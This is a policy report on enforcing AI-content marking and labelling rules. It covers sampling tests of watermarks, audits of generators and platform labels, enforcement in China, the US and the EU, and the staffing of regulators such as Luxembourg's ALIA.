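If a share *p* of a system's outputs lacks a mark, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs all carry one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if all 300 outputs carry a mark, the regulator can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the system's outputs lack one.

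If none of *n* tested outputs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 / *n*. One failure raises the limit but doesn't invalidate the test.

| Outputs tested | Found without a mark | Failure rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The outputs have to be separate, because altered copies of one picture tend to pass or fail together. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore treat each original as one unit. Thirty pictures with ten altered copies of each make 300 files but count as only 30 units, so the limit would be closer to 9.5% than 1%.

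The result also applies only to the outputs the regulator sampled. If the app marks everything but the developers' interface marks nothing, a sample of 300 outputs from the app will contain no unmarked ones. If a system has five such routes, testing each to the same 1% limit takes 1,500 outputs. Even a 1% failure rate would leave 100 million of ten billion images unmarked.

The same approach works for text, even though text watermarks are hard to detect in a single passage. Suppose a regulator generates 300 passages of 200 tokens each and runs them through a company's detector that is no better than the one Nemecek and colleagues used. The detector should flag about 117 of them (39%) if the system applies the watermark and about three (1%) if it doesn't. Those results are easy to tell apart, even though the detector misses most of the marked passages.

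### Fifty image generators

The best published check of real products predates the legal duty. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 image generators found through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They made at least two images with each, using a neutral prompt ("A PhD student") and a request for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. When a system refused, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read the companies' documentation.

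Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) marked their images in a way that software could read, and five of those did so only for some images. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini appeared to use both, which is close to what the code now requires.

Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models had marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of the others were apps built on someone else's model, and the researchers found that marks in a model maker's own product didn't automatically carry over to apps that used the model. An app that sells pictures under its own name is a provider with its own duty to mark them, so a regulator would probably find most breaches among these apps.

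Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems (18%) could put one on the deepfake image, but only four (8%) did so by default and for all users. The legal duty to label a deepfake falls on the deployer who publishes it, and the code only encourages providers to offer a label. So although the 8% is often read as a failure rate, it is better evidence of how little the tools helped people who needed to add a label.

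The 38% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers could detect only watermarks with a public detector, so they may have missed some. They also accepted a company's statement that it marked its images, even if they couldn't find the mark. They tested only two images per system, and a system that marked 80% of its output would have a 64% chance of marking both.

Much has changed since the study. ChatGPT's images, for example, had only C2PA metadata then and now also have SynthID. The largest providers would probably do better today, but it is unclear whether the small apps would. No comparable test of products on sale seems to have appeared since August 2026. Nemecek and colleagues' test in September and Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark in October both examined published methods, not whether companies apply them. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection software,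 so a regulator could cheaply repeat their study with more images.

### Where marks fail

Even if a provider marks everything, later alterations can make the marks undetectable. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says this may happen to SynthID after many alterations. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, watermarks and fingerprints (codes calculated from a picture and matched against a register) together identified 69% of altered copies of images. The benchmark tested openly available methods, and SynthID might do better.

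People can also remove marks deliberately. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. According to theoretical work on text, someone who can judge a text's quality and keep rewriting it can in principle remove any watermark that doesn't spoil the writing. Marks are still useful because most people who share a picture aren't trying to hide its origin, but they are least reliable for the deepfakes a regulator most wants to catch.

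People can run a freely downloadable model on their own computers without adding any mark. In the study of 50 generators, none of the five models that the researchers ran through Hugging Face's standard interface marked its images. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that the makers of many commercial tools also have little incentive to mark anything. The code encourages model makers to build the watermark into the model itself, which would help when people use the model unchanged but would not stop those who set out to avoid the watermark.

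Nemecek and colleagues object that nobody outside the companies can verify the text watermarks in use, because outsiders don't know how strongly a company applies its watermark, whether the company switches it off for predictable text, or how the detector is calibrated. That was a fair description in September, and it still holds for the general public, but regulators can apply to use Anthropic's detector and ask any signatory for its documentation. No independent body yet audits the secret keys, though, so a regulator has to take a company's word that it doesn't use different keys to identify different customers.

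### From a system to a single post

These limits are a much smaller problem for testing a system than for judging one post. An inspector who finds an unmarked picture on Instagram can't tell whether a camera took it, an AI system failed to mark it, or the mark was lost after the picture was made. OpenAI's tool therefore gives no definite answer when it finds no mark.

Many AI-generated pictures could lack a readable mark even if the providers that mark their output almost never missed one. Suppose 70% of the AI-generated pictures online come from systems that mark 99% of their output, the rest come from systems that mark nothing, and 80% of marks survive until somebody checks. Then about 55% of AI-generated pictures (0.7 × 0.99 × 0.8) have a readable mark, and a detector can't distinguish the other 45% from ordinary photographs.

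A detected mark is stronger evidence than a missing one, but it doesn't prove that AI wrote or drew the content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI mark on it. Translation is more likely to cause this, because Claude chooses every word, while correcting a few commas probably leaves too little to detect. Delbianco and colleagues add that a positive result doesn't show who edited, submitted or endorsed a text. They propose that detectors report results as supported, not supported or inconclusive.

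An inspector also has to know which detector to use. A regulator testing ChatGPT needs only OpenAI's, but for now one checking a post of unknown origin has to try one tool after another, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. If each of the code's 103 provider signatories had its own detector with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, and the errors were independent, running all 103 on a genuine photograph would give at least one false alarm about 10% of the time. In practice many companies share tools, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

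### Detectors for unmarked content

One reply is that regulators don't need marks, because some software looks for typical signs of AI in the content itself, such as phrases that AI models overuse, and needs no cooperation from the provider. Pangram Labs, which sells such a detector for text, argues in *AI watermarking* (2026) that people can easily bypass watermarks. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but the limits described above partly support it.

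Early detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy, and others wrongly flagged non-native English writers far more often than native speakers. The best ones have since improved a lot. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector, and found that Pangram's almost never flagged human writing or missed AI text. It was the only one that could keep false alarms below 0.5% without missing much AI text. Pangram's detector did far better than Nemecek and colleagues' watermark detector, whose detection rate on short passages was 39%, although the two tests used different texts.

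Those results come from AI models available in 2025 and may not hold for newer models that write differently. A watermark's false alarm rate is also easier to control than a detector's, because it depends on a secret key and a threshold rather than on how similar human and machine writing are. The European Commission's code, published in June 2026, makes detectors of unmarked content optional, on the grounds that they were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

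Even a very accurate detector would not replace marks in enforcement. It can't show that a newspaper broke the rules, because a newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article that an editor has reviewed. It also usually can't identify which system made the content, as Gowal and colleagues note, so a regulator that found 1,000 unmarked AI pictures still might not know which provider to pursue. The regulator could ask the people who posted the pictures which tools they had used, then test those tools.

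## How much AI content on platforms is labelled, and what has enforcement achieved so far?

Viewers can't see a mark in a file until someone turns it into a visible label, and on social media this is mostly up to the platforms. Researchers have tested how well platforms do this in two ways. Some upload files they know are AI-generated and check whether the platform labels them. Others collect existing posts, judge which ones are AI-generated and count the labels. Uploading gives more reliable results because researchers know which files need a label, but collected posts are closer to what people see.

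### Uploading AI-generated files

The person posting AI content can label it by switching on a setting. The platform can also add a label, usually because it has read signed metadata or a watermark in the file, or because its own AI tool made the content. Upload tests measure labelling by platforms.

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

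For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters uploaded a single video made with OpenAI's generator Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms removed the signed metadata, so viewers there couldn't use it to check where the video came from.

Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, using more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

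Many of the misses happened because platforms and generators used different metadata, according to IPTC, which maintains a metadata standard for news photographs. Meta's generator recorded that AI had made a picture in an IPTC field, while OpenAI and Google recorded it in different versions of C2PA metadata. Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC field and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both, but couldn't handle Google's version. A provider's marks could therefore pass a regulator's test while most platforms still left its pictures unlabelled.

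*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is the newest audit, by a researcher in St. Gallen and the Maastricht group that examined the 50 image generators. On 21 September 2026, seven weeks after Article 50 took effect, they uploaded 17 files from ten popular AI tools. After 24 hours, Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, for a total of 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

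Two of the files, from the video company Luma, had no machine-readable mark that the researchers could find. Excluding those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%), so they missed about a third of the uploads that carried a mark. TikTok and YouTube, for example, didn't label the files from OpenAI. Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of the Luma files, which suggests that they can also recognise AI content without a mark. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026.

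Instagram's measured labelling rate rose from 14% to 82% in six months, but the increase seems overstated because the two samples are not comparable. The first was 105 images from three tools, and the second was 17 files from ten. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Instagram now labels files from Google and OpenAI, whose metadata it apparently ignored in March.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the metadata was gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read had survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a signed record of its own label. A labelled clip saved from one platform and posted on another will therefore often have no metadata, so the second platform has to find the watermark or rely on the uploader to disclose that the clip is AI-generated.

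### Collecting posts that are already online

People who post AI content don't always want viewers to know, so labelling rates for collected posts tend to be lower.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025, using hashtags such as #health and #trump. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter of the top TikTok results contained AI imagery. Around half of those posts had a label or some other disclosure, and creators had added all but one of the labels. On Instagram, 3 of 13 AI posts had a label or other disclosure. Of the videos that mixed real and AI-generated footage, 17% had a label, compared with 53% of wholly generated ones, although mixed videos may well be more misleading.

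*Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch et al., 2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that post almost nothing but AI content. In the roughly 25,000 posts for which it breaks down labelling, creators had disclosed the use of AI in 42%, either with the platform's label or in the description. TikTok itself had labelled 1.4%, and 55% had no disclosure.

Only 10% of the creators labelled everything, 30% labelled nothing, and the other 60% labelled some posts but not others. This last group evidently knew that labels existed, so ignorance can't explain most of the missing labels. Some of the unlabelled posts may not have needed labels, because TikTok requires them only on realistic content and several accounts posted cartoon-like animals and other animations. The 55% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how often creators broke TikTok's rule.

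It is unclear what creators gain by leaving the label off. Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant link between a video's reach and whether it had a label. YouTube has promised that labelled videos will keep their place in recommendations and their advertising income, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). But Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two experiments in which labels reduced engagement. As with paid posts, creators may overestimate how much disclosure would hurt them.

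The platforms' own rules also leave gaps. In August 2026 Instagram required creators to declare photorealistic video and realistic sound, but not still images. X offered a setting for declaring AI content but didn't require anyone to use it.

Labels are rarest on the AI content that can do the most harm. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports that only 16.5% of the false or misleading AI-generated posts in its sample were visibly marked as synthetic. European fact-checkers and researchers drew the sample in October 2025 from posts about subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They took 500 posts per platform and country, and gave widely viewed posts a higher chance of selection.

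Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for deepfakes using the Commission's July 2026 guidelines. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026, and three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500. In the 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. Because the number of deepfakes was small, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be between 20% and 48%. Labelling rates were generally much higher in the other 100 posts, found with terms such as "madewithai", probably because people who advertise their use of AI have no reason to hide it.

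The deepfakes the annotators found had a median of 160,000 views. They called a post AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

| Sample | Date | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 516 test posts on five platforms | Autumn 2025 | 33% |
| One test video on eight platforms | October 2025 | 1 of 8 |
| More than 200 test posts on five platforms | March 2026 | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn, Pinterest) |
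| 59 test posts on four platforms | September 2026 | 61% |
| AI imagery in TikTok search results | June 2025 | About half |
| About 25,000 posts by AI-only TikTok accounts | August–September 2025 | 43%, including descriptions |
| False or misleading AI posts on six platforms | October 2025 | 16.5% |
| 43 deepfakes on four platforms | August 2026 | 33% |

None of these figures measures compliance with Article 50. Many of the deepfakes in the last row may date from before 2 August 2026, and private individuals may have posted others. The law would not require a label in either case. The AI Act also does not require platforms to label what other people post.

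The upload tests are the better guide to what platforms can do, because reading a mark in a file requires no judgement about truth, satire or whether somebody acted in a personal capacity. Platforms still missed about a third of marked files in September.

### Penalties in China

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, 11 months before the EU's. On 12 February 2026 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published cases of platforms that had carried AI content without the required labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. The enforcement campaign led to penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). The breaches included made-up stories, fake incidents and impersonations of public figures.

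In April the regulator punished three platforms for breaking the labelling rules. *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions official inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, but no fines for the platforms.

A larger campaign began at the end of April. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 6 million items and acted against more than 26,000 accounts in the first phase. By 2 September, they had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against another 49,000 accounts in the second phase.

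Those larger totals cover more than labelling violations. The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign also covered "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). A correctly labelled video could still break these rules. Of the published totals, the 543,000 items from February are the best guide to labelling enforcement, though even these include content that was false as well as unlabelled.

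The police also bring cases. In August they published 14 about online rumours that had harmed businesses. Several involved AI, including a fake video of a car crash, and most of the people responsible received administrative penalties, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). In November they published ten more. They took criminal measures against one user who had made a video of a glass-bottomed tourist bridge collapsing and advised people to stay at home, according to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). In both sets, the authorities described the offence as spreading a rumour.

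### What the Chinese totals leave unknown

The Chinese authorities have published the number of items removed in the February campaign, 543,000, but not what share of AI content carries the required label. Without that share, the number removed doesn't show how much of the unlabelled content the campaign caught. Xinhua reported that people in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025. Suppose every item removed was one of these clips. If one clip in 1,000 had gone online without a label, there would have been 2 million breaches, and the campaign would have removed 27% of them. If one in 20 had, there would have been 100 million breaches, and the campaign would have removed about 0.5%.

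We also can't tell from the totals whether enforcement is becoming more effective. In the first phase of the 2025 campaign, before labels were compulsory, authorities removed over 960,000 items and penalised or closed more than 3,700 accounts, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The first phase in 2026 produced about six times as many removals and seven times as many account penalties. But the output of AI clips grew 14-fold in 2025, so the share of bad content that the authorities caught may have fallen.

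Outsiders can't check the removed items either, so they can't tell how many were real breaches. Western platforms publish similar totals. TikTok has announced that it hosts 1.3 billion labelled AI videos, but that figure doesn't show how many unlabelled ones it hosts. Repeating Indicator's upload test on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, would show more about compliance than another campaign total.

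### India, South Korea and the United States

Official penalty counts will be a poor guide to enforcement in India. The main threat to platforms there is losing their legal protection from liability for users' posts. That threat matters only when somebody sues or prosecutes a platform over a particular post and the court decides that the platform ignored the rules. Platforms could therefore face a lot of pressure without any regulator announcing a case.

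South Korea's ministry has promised not to issue fines before 22 January 2027, but it can still advise companies. The Korean campaign against hidden endorsements suggests that a regulator's advice can have some effect, though the companies contacted in that campaign knew that the Fair Trade Commission could punish them.

In the United States, the courts have been the main obstacle to enforcement. More than half the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, many of which allow such content if it carries a label. California passed two in 2024. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and the other restricted who could distribute it and required a label on parody. The creator of a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert sued. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the second law, partly because a label of the required size would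 have filled the parody's whole screen. In August 2025 he struck down both laws. He found that the first conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and that the second violated the First Amendment.

The best-known American penalty for an election deepfake was for falsifying a caller's number, not for breaking a labelling law. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges the following year. The case shows that regulators can use an older rule to penalise the person behind a deepfake when that person has also broken the older rule and the violation is easier to prove.

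### The first months in the European Union

The EU's duties are too new to learn much from cases. By 5 December 2026, the duty to label deepfakes had applied for four months and the marking duty for existing systems for three days. An authority that opened an Article 50 case on the first possible day and took as long as the Commission did in its case against X would reach a decision in July 2028. A national authority that started the same day and worked as fast as Ofcom did in its *Hollyoaks* case could finish in January 2027, but many countries were still setting up their authorities when the duty began.

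Experts warned just before the duty took effect that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026). The mismatched metadata that IPTC found in March is an example of both.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can already act against whole platforms. Its 2024 election guidelines recommend that the largest platforms clearly label deepfakes and keep the labels when people reshare the content. Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload test shows that most platforms don't yet attach anything to a file that would preserve the label when someone moves a clip elsewhere.

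The Commission's public records are less useful. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a DSA database, but users can't filter it for decisions to add a label. Only Instagram and X seem to use its "synthetic media" tag. Instagram removed or demoted 99.97% of the content it reported with that tag between January 2025 and September 2026. The database evidently leaves out most of Instagram's labelling, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found AI labels on 34% of the Instagram posts they collected.

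### Does China show that mass enforcement is possible?

China has enforced labelling on a much larger scale than Western regulators. The FCC took action in 22 sponsorship cases in 12 years, and the ASA listed about 28 influencers in nearly five. China's regulator penalised 13,421 accounts in one campaign about unlabelled AI content. Some people may conclude that labelling rules can be enforced on platforms and that Western authorities lack only the will.

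This is partly right. The campaigns show that platforms can find and remove very large amounts of content when a government insists, and that a regulator needn't do the searching itself. According to the Cyberspace Administration, ten large platforms, including Douyin, Weibo and Bilibili, strengthened their detection systems and expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices.

But the Chinese regulator has powers that European ones lack. It can order platforms to step up their inspections, and Chinese platforms must verify their users' identities, so anonymous accounts hinder enforcement much less than they did in Hungary. The DSA forbids governments to impose a general duty on platforms to monitor users' posts. It also requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and to give them a way to complain.

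Those limits protect people from the kind of enforcement that China's regulator also carries out. In September 2025 it began a two-month campaign against content that spreads "pessimistic and negative sentiments", including complaints about bosses and posts about family trauma (Global Voices, *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online*, 2025). *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) reported that police also punished two people for mocking a village official over "gold" earrings. When the same authorities decide what counts as a rumour, a removal total will mix deceptive deepfakes with speech that is merely unwelcome, and outsiders can't tell how much of each was removed.

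Removal also doesn't inform viewers, which is the purpose of a labelling rule. A label leaves the post up, so a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal and is easier to correct. In the sample of 500 posts, 323 did not look AI-generated to the annotators, and five of those had an AI label. Even if all five labels were wrong, the error rate on such posts would be about 1.5%.

Creators still need a way to challenge a wrong label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when the platform had labelled human-made work as AI-generated. YouTube now lets creators remove labels that its internal detection system has added, but not those based on more reliable signals, such as metadata.

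European governments could adopt China's requirement that platforms check uploaded files for marks and label what they find, but not its removal campaigns. California will require something similar of large platforms from January 2027. The requirement would not help with deepfakes whose makers have removed the marks, but it would cover the one-third of marked files that platforms missed in September.

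## Could a media regulator do this work at platform scale?

China's internet regulator can order platforms to search their own services, but a European media regulator depends much more on its own staff, which may be very small. ALIA, which would check both marks and labels under Luxembourg's bill, had 13 employees and a director at the end of 2025. If a regulator that small could do this work, most others could too.

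ALIA already supervises 296 television services, 87 video-on-demand services, 19 radio services and 16 video-sharing platforms, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). In 2025 it made 24 decisions, 22 of them after complaints. Of the 24 cases, it closed 20 without action, issued two fines and a reprimand, and was still investigating the remaining one. The larger fine, €25,000, was the legal maximum.

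### What ALIA said it would need

Luxembourg's government asked ALIA for its view of the bill. In its March 2025 reply, *Avis de l’Autorité luxembourgeoise indépendante de l’audiovisuel* (2025), ALIA welcomes the new role but notes that it would include companies ALIA has never supervised. Luxembourg's 1991 media law covers electronic media services, while the AI Act covers anyone, anywhere, who develops a generative AI system whose output people use in the EU. The Omnibus has since moved supervision of the largest of these companies to the AI Office, but many small ones remain.

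ALIA expected there to be even more deployers, because thousands of people can make deepfakes with one company's system. In its example, a Luxembourg influencer makes a deepfake with an American tool. The influencer has to label the deepfake, and ALIA would have to check for the label.

For this work ALIA wanted software that reads watermarks, signed metadata and other marks, and a tool that recognises deepfakes, since people often can't. It also wanted training for its staff and a new complaints procedure, separate from the one under the 1991 law. It planned to search for breaches as well as wait for complaints. When a news site published AI-written text without a label, ALIA would have to check that an editor had reviewed it.

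By the end of 2025 ALIA had adapted its complaints procedure, classified the kinds of deepfake that matter in Luxembourg and taken first steps towards its own detector. Checking content for AI marks has become easier since then, because signatories to the Commission's code must give regulators free access to their detection tools. ALIA's own detector seems a poor use of a small budget. ALIA would have to keep retraining it as AI models changed, and even a good detector couldn't show that the person who posted a deepfake had a duty to label it.

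ALIA's recruitment suggests that it can grow only slowly. In December 2025 it advertised for one lawyer, and linked the post to its expanding duties under the media and AI bills (ALIA's *Un Juriste (m/f)* (2025)). A lawyer can help ALIA write decisions that survive an appeal, but it would need an engineer to test watermarks.

The bill was still pending on 10 July 2026, 23 days before Article 50 took effect. That day the Conseil d'État (2026), which reviews Luxembourg's bills, formally objected to several provisions. One problem was that if a bank and a radio station used the same AI system, people might complain about it to different authorities. The bill had no rule for which authority would lead or how the authorities would avoid contradictory penalties.

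### Staff and money

ALIA's income in 2025 was €2.65 million. About €1.85 million appears to have come from the state and the rest from fees that media services pay. Staff cost €1.72 million.

Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán is much larger. Its average number of employees rose from 69 to 156 in 2024, and its staff costs more than tripled to €12.74 million, according to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. The regulator's *2026 Estimates* (2026) sets out plans for 303 staff and five commissioners by the end of 2026, about 22 times ALIA's headcount. These staff also cover broadcasting and online safety, so only a small share of them could work on AI labels.

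The Commission's AI Office added 38 people in July 2026 to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). That is more than twice ALIA's entire staff, but the AI Act also makes the Commission responsible for the risk that AI models help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The Commission has to divide its attention between those risks and missing watermarks.

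### Reading everything or taking a sample

Reading a million posts at two minutes each would take ALIA 33,333 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. All 13 of its employees could finish in a little over 18 months if they did nothing else. At the Irish regulator's average staff cost in 2024, about €82,000 a person, the work would cost €1.6 million, or about 60% of ALIA's annual income.

A million posts is also very few compared with the 1.3 billion AI videos that TikTok says it has labelled. Checking those videos alone would take about 26,000 staff-years.

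Estimating how often a platform labels AI content is far cheaper. If the true labelling rate is *p* and the regulator checks *n* randomly chosen AI-made posts, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is widest when *p* is 50%. For 400 posts it is then 4.9 percentage points, and checking them takes 13 hours. The number of posts on the platform doesn't appear in the formula, so 400 are enough whether the platform hosts a million AI videos or a billion.

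The 13-hour estimate applies only if the regulator already knows the posts are AI-made. It would know this if it uploaded its own test files, but making and posting them would take extra time, and the test would show only how well the platform labels files automatically. Finding other people's AI-made posts takes longer. Only about one in nine of the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with search terms such as "flood" and "war" was a deepfake, so a regulator would have to check about 3,700 posts to find 400 deepfakes. This would take one person about 124 hours, or three weeks, and the sample would still miss the most convincing fakes.

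So even ALIA could publish a labelling rate for each big platform every year. The rate would show whether the platform's system works, but ALIA would not catch the people who posted the other unlabelled deepfakes.

### Three tasks of very different size

| Task | Number of targets | Who has jurisdiction | Closest earlier regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing providers' marks | Probably hundreds of AI systems | AI Office for the largest, national authorities for the rest | Ofcom's checks of broadcasters' recordings |
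| Supervising platforms' labelling systems | Perhaps a dozen large platforms | Mainly the European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | The Commission's case over X's advertising archive |
| Catching individual deployers | Any business, party, news site or influencer that publishes AI content | National authorities | Influencer advertising |

**Testing marks** is the most manageable task because the regulator generates its own evidence. An engineer might need a week per system to open accounts, generate 1,500 outputs with a script and investigate the failures. If national authorities were responsible for 100 systems, two engineers could test them all in about a year at that rate. ALIA could probably afford two engineers, though it would have to repeat the tests whenever the systems changed.

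As in broadcasting regulation, the regulator knows whom it is checking and can obtain the evidence when it likes. But a small app developer outside the EU may ignore ALIA's letters and has no Luxembourg licence to lose. An authority would then have to try to get the app removed from the market, which is slower than asking a broadcaster for a recording.

Supervising platforms involves the fewest targets, and the Commission leads supervision of the largest ones under the Digital Services Act. In Luxembourg, the competition authority coordinates work under that Act, and ALIA contributes on elections and the protection of minors. ALIA could probably contribute most by running its own upload tests and sending the results to the Commission as evidence.

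ALIA has supervised a platform's systems before, when it examined how users' ages were checked. All 16 video platforms under its authority carry pornography and belong to two related companies. In 2022 ALIA asked the provider how it kept children out, and learned that the main check was a pop-up window where users declared their own age. ALIA explained which methods it would accept, and the provider gradually introduced stronger checks, using independent companies to verify identity documents or estimate age from a person's face.

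In 2024 ALIA received evidence that minors could still access the platform LiveJasmin, and opened a case on its own initiative. It found that the provider had not extended the stronger checks to every EU country, although its duty under Luxembourg law applied across the EU. ALIA's board ruled against the platform in August 2025.

The case shows that a tiny regulator can get a platform to change its systems without judging individual videos, but it took about three years and concerned one provider that was already under ALIA's authority. A regulator could likewise ask a platform how it reads watermarks, then upload files to test the answer. It should run the tests from several countries, because the provider's checks worked in Luxembourg but not elsewhere.

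**Catching individual deployers** is the task that looks out of reach, because an unlabelled deepfake usually leaves even less evidence than a hidden advert.

Suppose businesses and influencers in Luxembourg publish 2,000 unlabelled deepfakes a year. If all 24 of ALIA's annual decisions led to fines for these deepfakes, the chance of a fine for each one would be 1.2%. If leaving off the label gained the publisher €500, the fine would have to exceed about €41,700 to outweigh that gain. A small business can't be fined more than 3% of its turnover, so its turnover would have to be above €1.4 million for it to receive a fine that large. The threat of a fine would therefore be too weak on its own to deter most influencers.

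Enforcement is more likely to work for deployers that the regulator already knows. ALIA has contact details for all 418 services it supervises, and most have a reputation to protect. If broadcasters and advertising agencies label their deepfakes consistently, a regulator could leave most anonymous accounts to the platforms' automatic labelling, even though it is imperfect.

### Who should have the job?

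German institutions argued over this while the government was drafting its law. The media authorities and state governments wanted media regulators to oversee media companies' use of AI, and based their case partly on experience. Medienanstalt NRW's *Revision der AVMD-RL* (2025) reports that the media authorities and prosecutors deal with every case of illegal content on the largest platforms within two weeks. The authority also argues that Germany's federal structure helps its regulators work efficiently.

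Two weeks is quick, but a regulator can usually tell that content is illegal by looking at it. An unlabelled AI video can look lawful, and experience in recognising hate speech helps little in finding out who made the video.

The argument from independence is stronger. The Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz points out that the German constitution requires media supervision to be free of state influence, and that EU media law requires regulators to be legally and functionally independent of governments. Ruth Meyer, who heads Saarland's media authority and coordinates the German authorities' work on AI, writes in *KI im Mediensektor* that trust is the currency of every democracy (Meyer, 2026). Government supervision of newsrooms could weaken that trust.

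By contrast, Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of authors' and performers' groups, wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to be expressly responsible for Article 50. It also asked for annual public reports on compliance and a complaints procedure for artists. The city-state of Hamburg thought it essential to involve the data protection authorities. The final law split the work between the Bundesnetzagentur and the authorities that the states name.

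The EU went further towards central control when the Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for the best-known systems. Luxembourg spread the work across existing bodies. CNPD's *AI Act* (2025), from the country's data protection authority, says that extending their mandates ensures continuity, avoids overlap and uses their expertise. The Conseil d'État's objection suggests that the overlap remains.

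Much of the disagreement comes from treating marks and labels as one job. Checking whether a file contains a watermark is a technical task, so a central body with engineers is the better choice for it, and ALIA's experience with misleading advertising adds little. Deciding whether a video is satire, or whether an editor really checked an article, involves judgements about speech. An independent media regulator should make those judgements, even if it is slower.

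Media regulators aren't completely independent, however. ALIA seems to get about 70% of its income from the state, and Coimisiún na Meán needed a minister's approval for 98 extra posts. A government that disliked a regulator's decisions could leave it short of staff without interfering in a case.

### Making a small staff go further

The best way for regulators to save work on testing marks is to share it. If each of the 27 EU countries needed two engineers to test the same 100 systems, 54 people would be doing work that two could do. A shared laboratory could run the tests once and send the results to every authority, which could then concentrate on companies that failed. The laboratory would have to keep its prompts and accounts secret so that companies couldn't prepare for the tests.

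The EU's closest equivalent is its Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. National authorities can ask the panel for support, which gives small countries access to the same expertise as large ones (Pinto, 2025, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*). The panel also has to warn the AI Office about dangerous general-purpose models, so it is better suited to helping with difficult cases than to running thousands of routine tests.

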